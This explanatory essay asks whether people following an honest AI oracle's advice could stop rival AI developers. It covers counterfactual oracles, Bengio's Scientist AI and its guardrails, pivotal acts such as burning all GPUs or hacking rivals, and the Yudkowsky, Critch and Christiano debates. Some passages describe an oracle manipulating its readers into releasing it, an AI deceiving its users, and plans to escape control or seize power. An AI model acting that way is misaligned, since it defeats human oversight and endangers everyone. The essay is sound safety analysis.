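# Whether People Acting on an Oracle's Advice Could Stop Rival AI Developers

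## Oracles, agents and the problem of other developers

In AI safety research, an *oracle* is an AI system that answers questions and takes no other action. An *agent* is a system that chooses actions to achieve goals. Some researchers would like the most powerful AI systems to be oracles, because a system that only answers questions has fewer ways to do harm, whether through its own goals or by accident. Their proposal does not address what happens if one developer builds an oracle and others keep building agents.

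Suppose a company has finished an oracle, and its staff have good reason to trust the answers. Three rivals, one of them in another country, are four to nine months behind, and all three are building agents that the company's researchers expect to escape human control. Selling the oracle or using it to cure diseases would not change what the rivals release next year, so the staff ask the oracle how to stop them. It returns a plan, but people have to make the calls, sign the orders and spend the money before the nearest rival finishes its agent. The company's *lead*, the time between its reaching a capability and its nearest rival reaching it, is four months. A *rival developer* is any company, state or group that could build a dangerous AI agent if nobody stops it, so there may also be rivals the company has missed.

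### What separates an oracle from an agent

*Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and roughly divides question-answering systems that have no goals into three types. An advisor gathers data and works out what its users ought to do. A question-answerer computes the answer to a particular question, and a predictor turns a body of data into probabilities for future data. "How do we stop the other three?" is a question for an advisor. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a predictor, so the company's staff would have to write candidate plans, or have software write them, and ask how likely each one is to work.

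People read an oracle's answers and act on them, so even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from this problem. It assumes an arbitrarily intelligent, reward-seeking oracle with at least one output that would eventually lead its users to release it. If release brings the highest reward, the oracle picks that output. The paper's main remedy is the "counterfactual oracle", which earns reward only in rare episodes, called erasures, when nobody reads the answer and an automatic system later compares it with what happened. If F is the quantity to be predicted and o is the oracle's answer, the reward is I × S(F, o). Here I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The oracle therefore does best by reporting what it expects F to be in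 a world where no one sees its answer.

This removes the incentive to manipulate readers, but the forecasts can be wrong once people read them. In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, whose investors and customers respond to published forecasts. One fictional company would have made 6 without a forecast, but made 7.8 after the network forecast 6. The network's error fell to zero in the erased episodes but stayed well above zero when the public saw the forecasts. A plan for stopping rivals is an extreme case of this problem, because the company wants to know what will happen if it reads the plan and acts on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is erased. Similarly, someone would have to try the plan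 on the rivals without seeing the forecast of its success.

What would have to be true of a system for it to count as an agent? Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, treat agency as a matter of degree, with three components:

- **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire knowledge and to reason with it.
- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system and the channels through which it can affect the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, in their example, may be very intelligent and yet has none.
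- **Goal-directedness** is a preference for one outcome in the environment over another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier whose builders train it only to fit its data has no such preference, but it acquires one if they artificially give one class twice the weight of another.

Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three components to pose the dangers that concern them, above all an irreversible loss of human control, and that removing any one would deal with most of the risk. As a precaution, they aim to eliminate goal-directedness and also minimize affordances. Their argument considers the machine alone. In the company's case, the staff supply the missing components, because they want the rivals stopped and have money, lawyers and telephones. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an AI confined to one computer has some affordances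 through its human operators.

### Scientist AI and what it is for

Bengio's proposed system, *Scientist AI*, is the obvious candidate for the company's oracle. It learns to explain and predict the world and, in its original form, pursues no goals in it. In *Introducing LawZero*, the post in which he launched a non-profit to develop the system, Bengio compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

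The 2025 design has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that would explain the available observations, and gives each theory a weight that depends on how well it fits them and how briefly one can state it. Ten extra bits of description cut a theory's prior weight by a factor of 1,024. An *inference machine* then takes a question X and a possible answer Y and estimates the probability that Y is true, averaging over the theories T in proportion to their weight given the data D:

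P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

Suppose the staff ask whether a rival would halt its project in return for a share in the oracle. One theory, with weight 0.6, is that the rival races only because it fears losing, which would make the chance of a halt 0.9. The other, with weight 0.4, is that a defence ministry is behind the project, which would make the chance 0.2. The inference machine returns the weighted average, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A system that used only the likelier theory would return 0.9, and the staff might make the offer with far too much confidence. In practice nobody can enumerate all the theories, so a neural network has to approximate the average. The system also keeps no memory between queries, so if the rival turns the offer down, the staff have to include that in their next question.

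Bengio and colleagues foresaw three main uses. Scientists would use the system to generate hypotheses and choose the experiments most likely to tell them apart. AI researchers would use it to find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and if so how. Developers would use it as a *guardrail* that blocks harmful outputs or actions. The guardrail would work out the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed output or action breaks at least one of them, and block it if that probability is above a set level.

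Stopping rivals is not among the three. A guardrail restrains an agent only where someone has chosen to install it, and a rival in a hurry may not. Better research tools could well help the rivals too, if they get hold of them. The work on superintelligence comes nearest, since Bengio and colleagues suggest that humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one. But the defender in that scenario is an agent, and the oracle's part is to help people design it. For the race between developers they look to global coordination, in the hope that countries will agree more readily on limits if they can have most of the benefits safely. Bengio still held in 2026, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast, that technical safety is not sufficient without international agreements. (By then he was also working on extending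 the design to agents.)

A guardrail might even hinder the company. In the 2025 proposal, a second copy of Scientist AI evaluates the questions people put to the first and withholds dangerous answers, such as bioweapon designs and propaganda. A detailed plan for disabling another firm's data centres seems like an answer it should withhold. This is less certain in the newer version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Its guardrail compares giving an answer with giving none, and withholds the answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. Giving no answer would leave the rivals at work, so whether the guardrail allowed the plan would depend heavily on which harms the designers had specified and the probability the oracle assigned to the rivals causing them.

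### Pivotal acts

The company wants its plan to produce a *pivotal act*. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its standard definition is in the entry *Pivotal act* on Arbital, a reference site for alignment theory: an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". "Pivotal" originally covered catastrophes as well, but researchers had settled on the favourable sense by late 2021. According to the forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, whose writer began to hear the term only in 2020, it spread when MIRI released a set of conversations in 2021, and most people probably picked it up from context without reading the definition. From here on, the term means only a single actor's deed large enough to prevent everyone else from building an AI that causes catastrophe.

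The narrowing matters because some acts on Arbital's list would not stop rival developers. One is to copy fifty human researchers into software and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that a four-month lead would give them about 3,300 years to work out how to make AI safe. Another item on the list, a limited AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, fits the company's purpose exactly. In the better case, it would prevent them only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. Arbital counts a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

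Arbital keeps the definition of "pivotal" strict because people are tempted to stretch it. Almost any useful result can look relevant to humanity's survival with enough intermediate steps, and a researcher who needs funding has a reason to add them. The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck that contains a few aces. Each ace is a superintelligence, red if it turns out well and black if it does not. Dealing another ordinary card does not change the aces still to come. A card that slowed the dealing by 1% would not be pivotal either, but one that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be.

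On this view, a safe oracle has only ordinary value unless someone finds a decisive use for it. Arbital's example is an oracle that can only produce proofs of theorems chosen in advance. A machine checks each proof and then discards it, so users learn only that the theorem is provable. That is about as safe as an oracle could be, but Arbital's *Oracle*, a companion entry, concedes that nobody can see how to save the world with it. The company's oracle can answer questions about chip supply, export law or the loyalties of a rival's engineers, which makes it far more useful but also less obviously safe.

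### Two questions about the people

Whether people could carry out such advice in time depends on how quickly they can decide and act, how long they can hide their preparations, and what force they can use before rivals catch up. Yudkowsky thinks any plan mild enough for people to understand and carry out safely would be too weak to stop the rivals.

Following the oracle's plan could create a dangerous agent, whether or not it stops rival developers. The oracle and the people and institutions that carry out its advice form a *human-oracle system*. If those people do whatever the oracle recommends, the system has the oracle's intelligence, their affordances and a goal, which are the three components of an agent. If they examine each step and sometimes refuse, it is less clear whether the system counts as an agent, though they will certainly be slower. Even if the company stopped every rival,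 it could do so with a system no safer than theirs.

Both questions are hard even if the oracle is honest and competent, so this section assumes that it is and examines only the human side. That is a large assumption. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers are calibrated and not influenced by any preference about their consequences. They prove that, under certain assumptions about training, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is small. But they give only a list of requirements for one essential stage, converting raw text into statements that separate claims from facts. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, announced the proof in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which calls it a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

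Assuming that the oracle is competent as well as honest is a further concession. An honest predictor can still be wrong because it lacks data or computing power, and the 2026 safety argument does not cover such mistakes. It also does not cover deliberate misuse by people, and opinions would differ on whether the company's plan counts as misuse. Even if the oracle is honest and competent, there may be no good plan. The staff might submit a hundred plans and be told, correctly, that the best has a one-in-ten chance of working.

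## The case that advised humans are too weak to stop rivals

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with at least human ability across most kinds of thinking, will kill everyone. Several of the items together imply that no plan is both strong enough to stop rival developers and simple enough for people to check. If an oracle gave the best of a hundred plans a one-in-ten chance of working and the company's staff wrote a hundred more, Yudkowsky would expect the new plans to do no better. He was writing about powerful AI of any kind, but the problem is worse for an oracle, because people have to carry out whatever it proposes.

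He first argues that the world cannot just decide not to build AGI. Suitable chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors will be able to build it. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay this. It also wouldn't help for one developer to build something weak and harmless. A sponge is very safe, he writes, but building one does not prevent Facebook's AI researchers from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that the first developers have to use their AI for a pivotal act.

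His standard example is burning all the GPUs, the chips on which developers train large AI models. He does not recommend this, and calls it a "mild overestimate" of the power a pivotal act would require. In a comment under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, an essay on collective alternatives, he says he chose the example to be frank, since plans sound less frightening when they are vague. He thinks there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning an act that is too modest to be dangerous, would still stop every other developer, and is not something people can already do without the AI.

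Applied to an oracle, the argument has four premises:

1. Rivals will be able to build a catastrophic AI within months or a few years of the first developer.
2. Whatever would stop them is beyond what people can now do.
3. People cannot fully check a plan that is beyond their own ability before they carry it out.
4. It is not safe to carry out a plan that nobody can fully check.

If all four premises are true, an oracle's advice is either too weak to stop rivals or unsafe to follow. Yudkowsky leaves the last one implicit, probably because he is mostly thinking of an AI that might be trying to deceive its users.

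### What a developer gives up by building an oracle

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* discusses the same difficulty in a dialogue between Alice and Bob. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, because it sounds safe. Bob asks her to compare it with a *genie*, an AI that carries out orders in the world. A genie that could build its own nanotechnology might protect people from other AIs, at least for a while. Using answers to make the world safer seems much harder to Bob, unless the question is how to build a genie, in which case the oracle is no safer than the genie.

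Suppose, using invented numbers, that a genie has a 10% chance of being safe and, if it is safe, an 80% chance of stopping the rivals. Its chance of being safe and stopping them is then 8%. If an oracle were twice as likely to be safe, the people it advised would need a 40% chance of stopping the rivals to do equally well. Bob gives a more extreme example, in which an oracle only 0.01% safer than a genie would not be worth the lost chance of winning. He does not estimate the real difference, so his argument is a good reason to compare the two but does not yet show that the genie is preferable.

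Alice then puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, runs it inside three layers of simulation, tells it nothing about humans and limits it to a few bits per answer. Bob asks what use a few bits could be. Alice would ask which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger, but Bob replies that a hostile AI could pick the policy that favours some later hostile AI. They finally consider the oracle that only proves theorems its users chose beforehand, which Bob thinks is probably safe but useless. Alice suggests letting it propose theorems too, which would make it useful, but Bob worries that it could then slip something deadly into the design of future AIs.

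Bob's reply about the two policies depends on the oracle being hostile. If the oracle is honest, Alice's question is a good one. Ten bits are enough to identify the best of 1,024 plans, and if people wrote all of them, they understand every step of the best one, even if they cannot see why it would do better. Yudkowsky could still object that none of the plans would be strong enough to stop rivals.

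### How soon rivals would follow

Yudkowsky gives figures for the gap between developers but does not derive them. In a written discussion with AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021, he expected, at best, a period of three months to two years in which only a very few actors have AGI. In 2022 he wrote that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to. The company's rivals, four to nine months behind, are well inside this range.

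Few of his critics attack this premise directly. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who answered the list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), rejects much of it but agrees that keeping everyone from building powerful AI would take a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clearer. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, which collects the anonymous views of eight safety researchers at the AI company DeepMind, is more mixed. One thought that Western laboratories could feasibly cooperate and that this might be enough to gain time. That would lengthen the gap and give people more time to check a plan, but they would still need one.

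### Strength, knowledge and will

Yudkowsky argued in 2021, and more firmly in 2022, that stopping rivals is beyond human ability. In the 2021 discussion with Ngo, he said that if the feat did not require superintelligence, people could do it now, and that no such act exists "so far as I can tell". In 2022 he wrote without qualification that there are no pivotal weak acts. He reasons that the other developers do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the developer trying to stop them. If that developer cannot beat them today, it will have to rely on thinking that it could not have done itself. His example is an AI that posts scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, which might improve public debate but would not stop the other laboratories.

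People may be unable to do something because they are too weak or because they don't know how. Someone who tries a six-digit combination lock at one number every ten seconds may need 116 days to open it. Someone given the right number can open it in ten seconds, and immediately learns that the number was right. Similarly, an oracle might tell the company about a security flaw in a rival's training software, or identify the one supplier that all three rivals depend on. People with ordinary skill could act on this information, even if finding it might take superhuman research.

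The most detailed attempt to build a plan out of such advice is *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a forum post from April 2022. Its writer had earlier sketched what he himself called a stupid plan for a confined oracle, in the hope that others would improve it:

1. Use the oracle to make a very large amount of money, $100 billion or more.
2. Spend it on an international intelligence organisation that looks for dangerous AGI research.
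3. Persuade the people doing that research to stop, and help to enforce international bans on it.

The post argues that an AI which only proves theorems could support much of this if it is strong in computer science. It could find profitable results in finance or materials science, attack widely used cryptography and uncover unknown security flaws. The intelligence organisation seems affordable, since the post puts the US National Security Agency's annual budget at $10 billion and the CIA's at $15 billion. The writer admits that he has thought much less about stopping the research. A commenter replied that the post really contains two plans, one for making a lot of money and one for using it to save the world. The oracle mainly helps with the first, while the second depends on winning support from international organisations and governments. So the plan shows that people could do impressive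 things with an oracle's help, but it does not yet include a pivotal act.

Or people may know what would work but be unwilling to do it. A few governments acting together could close chip factories and seize data centres without an oracle's help. Yudkowsky partly recognises this. He thinks that every known pivotal act is outside the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public will seriously consider, and will stay there. Christiano agrees that restrictions on powerful computers would be an unusual political success. But he considers them much more likely than Yudkowsky considers survival, and thinks someone would need extreme confidence about politics to prefer that a laboratory seize power rather than influence policy in ordinary ways. A laboratory strong enough to restrict everyone's computers could dictate anything else too, so states would rightly see it as a threat to their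 existence.

If people lack the will to stop rivals, an oracle could help by finding evidence that would convince a minister, or terms that a rival would accept. The minister can assess the evidence and the rival's lawyers can read the offer without understanding anything beyond human ability. Whether institutions would then act, together and in the open, depends on politics, not on the limits of human thought.

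Yudkowsky's readers also objected that he was claiming far too much. One pointed out that it is hard to prove a negative. His argument from the strength of the other developers gives a reason to doubt that weak pivotal acts exist, and people have looked for them without finding any, but neither point proves that they are impossible. Two replies in the same discussion were meant to strengthen his case. According to the first, an AI able to get past the defences of every other laboratory could also get past those of its own. This is persuasive for an agent, but an oracle that explains how to break into a rival's data centre gives that ability to the staff and still has no access to anything itself. According to the second, an AI weak enough to be safe without further work cannot do anything that a committed group of people could not do without it. This may be true of weak AIs, but the oracle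 is supposed to be safe because it has no goals and takes no actions, not because it is weak.

The DeepMind researchers were divided on this item. Three of those who agreed attached conditions, for example that a pivotal act must be a discrete, powerful deed, or that the standard is to prevent any other AGI from ever existing. Another disagreed because there might be an engineering solution that doesn't need a very general agent. People also keep making new proposals. LessWrong's index of posts, *Pivotal Acts*, includes a September 2024 question about whether bacteria that decompose metal would count as a weak pivotal act, and an August 2025 post that offers "a better version" of the idea. The bacteria proposal probably supports Yudkowsky's side, because such bacteria do not sound very safe.

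The people who searched for a weak act and failed to find one were a fairly small group without a superhuman oracle. Their failure is decent evidence that no weak act is obvious, but poor evidence about what a much better searcher would find. Once the company has an honest oracle, the staff could ask it how likely it is that any plan would stop all three rivals and be understandable to outside experts. A very low probability would largely vindicate Yudkowsky.

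### Finding a plan and checking it

In the oracle's case, the argument depends mostly on premise 3, that people cannot fully check a plan beyond their own ability. People carry out every step of an oracle's plan, so it is beyond their ability only in the sense that they could not have thought of it. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on whether people can tell that such a plan is good.

Christiano thinks people can often check an oracle's answers, since in research and development it is "much, much easier" to verify something than to generate it in virtually every field. In an older LessWrong thread, *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, a commenter said people should use an oracle only if they can check its answer, even though they needed the AI to find it. Another commenter advised asking for a proof both in English and in a form that a machine can check.

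Mathematics provides the clearest example. In August 2026, OpenAI released a 249-page manuscript in which Astra, a model it had not yet made public, worked on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had been open for at least ten years (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the results as resolving the problems or making substantial progress on them. The manuscript came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Lean users mark any gap in a proof with the word "sorry", and according to Quartz these proofs contained none. A program that needs little computing power can therefore confirm a solution that mathematicians may have failed to find for a decade, without anyone having to trust the AI that found it. A person only has to make sure that the formal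 statement expresses the original problem.

Yudkowsky accepts this exception. He told Ngo that if an AI could save the world just by proving theorems, finding out how to build one would immediately become the obvious line of research. He therefore allows that some superhuman answers can be checked, but claims that nothing able to stop rival developers comes in a form as convenient as a proof.

Even in mathematics, checking is this easy only after someone has put the argument into formal language. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems, and notes that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the mistake. A comment under *My AI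 model delta compared to Christiano* suggests that people underestimate the difficulty because their belief that checking is easier than finding comes from NP, a class of computational problems defined, roughly, by having solutions that are easy to check. An intuition formed on such problems may not transfer to others.

Parts of a plan against rivals may resemble a proof, in that people can check them without understanding how the oracle found them. If the oracle describes a flaw in a rival's software, the company's engineers can install the same software on their own machines and test the attack. If it names a factory as the only source of some component, someone can go through the trade records. Competent people make checks like these all the time.

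The plan as a whole is harder to check, because the rivals will react to it. A thousand-step proof takes a thousand checks, but a six-stage plan can unfold in 10<sup>6</sup>, or a million, ways if the rivals can respond to each stage in ten ways. The plan may work in most of those cases and fail terribly in a few. The staff also cannot check it against a formal statement of the goal, since nobody can write "stop the rivals without causing a catastrophe" in a language like Lean. Nor can they rehearse it. Yudkowsky points out that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all the GPUs, because people will notice.

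This count is pessimistic in one respect, because a plan is easier to check if it leaves the rivals few useful replies. If the company quietly bought up the whole supply of a component that no one else could make for two years, it would hardly matter which of ten ways the rivals responded. The staff could reasonably ask the oracle for a plan like this even if it were slightly less likely to succeed than a more intricate one. But a plan that leaves opponents with no useful reply is likely to be forceful, and forceful plans alarm everybody else the most.

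Yudkowsky's list contains a fairly direct answer to Christiano. The AI is more capable than its users in whatever field they ask about, so they cannot check all the possibilities it considered. Its outputs take effect through a huge world that people only partly understand. Any pivotal act that people could not already perform will rely on facts they do not know, so they cannot work out what it does from their own knowledge. Yudkowsky compares this to showing an air conditioner's design to someone from the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold.

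That person could, however, build the machine and put a hand in front of it. Most examples people give of easy checking involve a finished thing that can be tested, such as a computer chip. The company could test the security flaw in this way, but it has only one chance with the whole plan. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strong for long plans in an uncontrolled environment. He goes too far when he adds that an AI whose actions people can fully understand in advance must be much weaker than humans in that field, because a mathematician can follow every line of a proof that no human managed to find. In their comments on this item, two of the DeepMind researchers disagreed with him, one on the grounds that verification is easier than generation and the other because they objected to the framing in terms of pivotal acts.

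### Acting on a plan that nobody can fully check

People often act on advice they cannot check. A patient agrees to an operation because of the surgeon's training and past results. An oracle could build up a record too. *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* suggested starting with questions whose answers are already known, so that the oracle could never tell a test from a real request. The company could do this with several thousand questions about supply chains and business negotiations, but not with attempts to shut down three AI laboratories, and the oracle's record on easier questions may not carry over.

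Yudkowsky's own safety standard is also lower than "fully check" suggests. He writes that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. People can judge whether a plan meets that standard without tracing its every consequence if they have a trustworthy estimate of that probability, which an honest, competent oracle provides. If the company's oracle put the chance at 2%, the plan would meet his standard even if the staff didn't understand why it works.

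He would probably not be satisfied, because he doubts that anyone will have an oracle they can trust this much. He argues that a strategically aware AI can choose its outputs to deceive its users, and that they cannot rule this out by watching how it behaves. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, a later restatement of the case in premises, similarly argues that there is no obvious way to keep a system capable of a pivotal act from using dangerous strategies unless it values human survival for its own sake. These are serious worries about real systems, but they are about whether an honest oracle is possible. If the company already has one, they do not show that its people are too weak or too ignorant to use it.

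Part of the worry survives. In a conversation in the post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, the speakers conclude that searching for powerful plans is equally dangerous whether an agent acts on the result or an oracle only prints it. Most ways of stopping every AI laboratory in the world would hurt a great many people, and a search that looks only for success will not avoid those plans. An honest oracle would admit the harm if asked, but the staff have to know what to ask. They would surely ask how many people the plan is likely to kill, but they might not think to ask whether it would start a war two years later or teach a fourth developer how to do the same thing to them.

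Broader questions would help somewhat. The staff could ask how likely a panel of outsiders, told everything that had happened, would be to regret the plan five years later. This would cover some harms that nobody in the company had thought of, but not harms that the panel would also miss or would have come to approve of by then.

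## The case that institutions can stop rivals together and in the open

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the company has to stop all three rivals itself. The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks this is the wrong task for the company. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he accepts that if the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he would say that "the world" rather than the group allows them to continue, because stopping them does not have to be the group's job. A company with an oracle could show governments and other developers what it has learned, and they could do most of the stopping through published laws and agreements.

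### Acts and processes

Critch calls this alternative a *pivotal process*, in which many people and institutions each contribute part of a change large enough to put humanity on a safer course. His example is an "AI immune system", which combines a far more secure internet with a network of devices ready to send out electromagnetic pulses that disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI agent. This system would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed the devices and installed them in their own territory.

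Critch thinks a process is safer because it can happen piece by piece, and easier because it does not keep alarming people who fear that someone is about to change the whole world without asking them. Working piece by piece would also make a plan easier to check. The company gets only one chance at a secret plan against its rivals, but a country can pass an inspection law, find out how developers evade it and amend it. Other countries can then copy the version that works. People would still depend on the oracle's advice, but they would mostly have to check only the next step, and their opponents' lawyers would point out mistakes.

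Yudkowsky replied that the immune system was too vague to compare with burning all the GPUs. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. These are fair questions, since the work could still require violence even if many institutions shared it.

Another commenter pointed out that "safer" is ambiguous. A project that waits for everyone's approval is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but waiting may make a disaster more likely overall, because somebody else could cause one in the meantime. His example was the US restrictions on COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented some harm from bad tests but, in his view, did much more harm by leaving people untested. With a lead of only four months, the company would have to take the risk of waiting seriously.

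### What planning to stop others does

Critch's main objection concerns the years before anyone acts. He imagines an institution that plans to use AGI to shut down every other project by force. He counts as force any method that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. The institution might hack into competitors' computers and destroy their data, or send tiny robots to find and break their hardware. It might also flood the media with AI-generated campaigns to get competitors closed by legal means, or show what it can do and threaten them.

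A group planning to stop its rivals on its own would need to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and Critch expects this to damage the group. Other institutions would not want to work with it. As the group grew, members would start to suspect colleagues with different opinions of planning to defect. If they ever got hold of a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut them down or defend themselves.

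People also leave the company and talk about its plans. Once competitors learn that the company is willing to break into their data centres, they have reason to fear for their control over the future and even their physical safety, so they race harder and take more risks. If the rival that is nine months behind reacts by dropping three months of safety tests, the plan has brought that rival three months closer and made its agent more dangerous before anyone has acted on it.

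Using an oracle does not avoid this. Critch objects to having an AGI "carry out or even prescribe" such an intervention, partly because the AGI might be deceptive. An honest oracle removes that worry for the company's staff, but the rivals cannot see that it is honest, and they would fear the staff even if they could.

The objection is weaker if the company never planned to stop anyone. If it built its oracle for medical research and asked about rivals only after finishing it, it would not have spent years frightening them. One commenter proposed a norm that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but a good person who happens to gain the ability should use it. He did not think the norm would necessarily speed up a race, since people who want to seize power will do so regardless. That seems too optimistic, because rivals who know about the norm would have to treat every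 leading developer as a possible attacker.

Critch thinks humanity should be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. He objects only to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build this capability.

### Banning gain-of-function research first

That suggestion sounded "obviously impossible in real life" to Yudkowsky. He told Critch to start by getting a ban on gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more infectious or more deadly. He said this should be "vastly simpler" and that they could discuss the harder task afterwards.

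The challenge targets the main mechanism in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*. Critch expects developers to produce surprising capabilities before they reach AGI, and to win support for regulation by demonstrating them to neutral, influential outsiders. Another commenter replied that gain-of-function research has had plenty of frightening demonstrations and ideas for regulating it, yet the world still has not banned it. It should be easier to regulate than AI, because everybody knows what a plague is and no huge industry depends on the experiments.

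This is good evidence that a frightening demonstration is not enough, but its bearing on a determined campaign is less clear. A participant in the same discussion vaguely remembered that leading biosecurity experts had not focused on a ban, because they saw easier ways to make progress. If so, the lack of a ban does not mean a serious attempt failed. Another participant thought governments might react more strongly to AI, because a system that could overthrow a state threatens the state itself.

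One reader of Critch's post thought the disagreement was mostly about institutions. The reader wrote that people who favour pivotal acts have considered regulation but are much more pessimistic about persuading governments, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. A commenter elsewhere claimed that aiming for a unilateral act raises the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, even after counting the hostile reactions, but gave no calculation. Someone arguing against him asked what a company would do after destroying the world's GPUs. Every government would regard it as an enemy and start to rebuild the chip factories, so the company would have to defeat or replace all those governments. If so, a company acting alone would still have to deal with governments.

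### Many smaller contributions

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided". He argues that aligned AI systems can greatly reduce the danger without a single decisive act. They can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively. This free energy presumably includes easy profits and unpatched security flaws.

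Suppose, for illustration, that rivals have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in each of five years. The total risk is then 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%. Better safety methods that halve the yearly risk would bring the total down to about 23%. If governments, persuaded by clear evidence of danger, also ended the dangerous period after three years, it would fall to about 14%. Together, these two contributions would remove about two thirds of the risk, although neither is a pivotal act.

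An oracle could do quite well at the first two of Christiano's tasks, since it can give research and evidence as answers. It could also find security flaws, but people would have to fix them.

Critics worry that the small contributions will not add up. The yearly risk in the example could just as well rise as AI systems improve, and then a few helpful measures might never end the dangerous period. One defender of gradual improvement compared the problem to making a nuclear power plant safe. Engineers do this mainly by adding layers of protection at many points, so that one failure does not lead to another, although heroic firefighters might occasionally save a plant. The comparison fits a single developer better than a race, because a plant's engineers have no competitors who gain by leaving out the layers.

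Christiano is not especially confident in institutions. In 2019 he put the chance that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes at about 50%, and he lowered his estimate after seeing the response to COVID-19. He also doubts that there will be a strong consensus about the risk before AI systems pose a meaningful chance of extinction every year. But he thinks an AI developer would find it even harder to take over the world in secret, and that governments would respond to such an attempt more forcefully than Yudkowsky expects.

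### Bengio's coalition of countries

Developers could make Christiano's contributions separately, but Bengio wants countries to make commitments to each other. In April 2026, he told the 80,000 Hours host Rob Wiblin that a safe design is not enough, because somebody could remove the guardrail or tell an AI to fend for itself. He also worried that people who keep control of their AI could use it to set up a worldwide dictatorship. He thought this was probably more likely than losing control of AI, partly because he now saw a technical way to avoid losing control.

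The simplest treaty Bengio has in mind contains three commitments. Countries that develop advanced AI would do it safely, using Scientist AI or another method that comes with strong assurances. They would not use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily. They would also share the benefits, since otherwise the arrangement would not be very stable. Bengio would like the whole world to decide together, but he would start with a group of democratic countries.

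The second commitment would probably rule out the company's original plan. A firm that shut down foreign competitors on its oracle's advice would be using advanced AI to dominate them, whatever its reasons. A coalition could ask those competitors to shut down and would have a better claim to make that decision. The third commitment also gives it something to offer them in return.

But a treaty binds only the countries that sign it, so a rival in a country that doesn't sign can continue as before. Bengio describes the race as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which companies and countries cut corners on safety because each would otherwise fall behind. A group of democracies could solve that problem among its members and still face it with everyone else. The group might also have to pay for the oracle. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, while a model on the scale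 of those built by the leading companies would cost billions.

### What an oracle could add to an agreement

How much an oracle could help depends on why the parties are racing. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model of a two-player race from the university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Its four parameters are the gap in capability between the players, the advantage that goes to the winner, the cost of losing control, and the uncertainty about whether the prize exists at all. Depending on their values, the players end up in one of four situations:

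- **Safe Harmony:** both pause.
- **Trust:** both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up.
- **Preemption:** both race.

An oracle would have little to do in Safe Harmony. In Trust, it could help the players find out whether the other side is keeping its word. In Subversion, according to the model, the laggard stops when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more than it had thought, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. The oracle could help most there by providing evidence of danger that the laggard's own scientists can check. In Preemption, better information would help only if it changed what the players thought they could win or lose.

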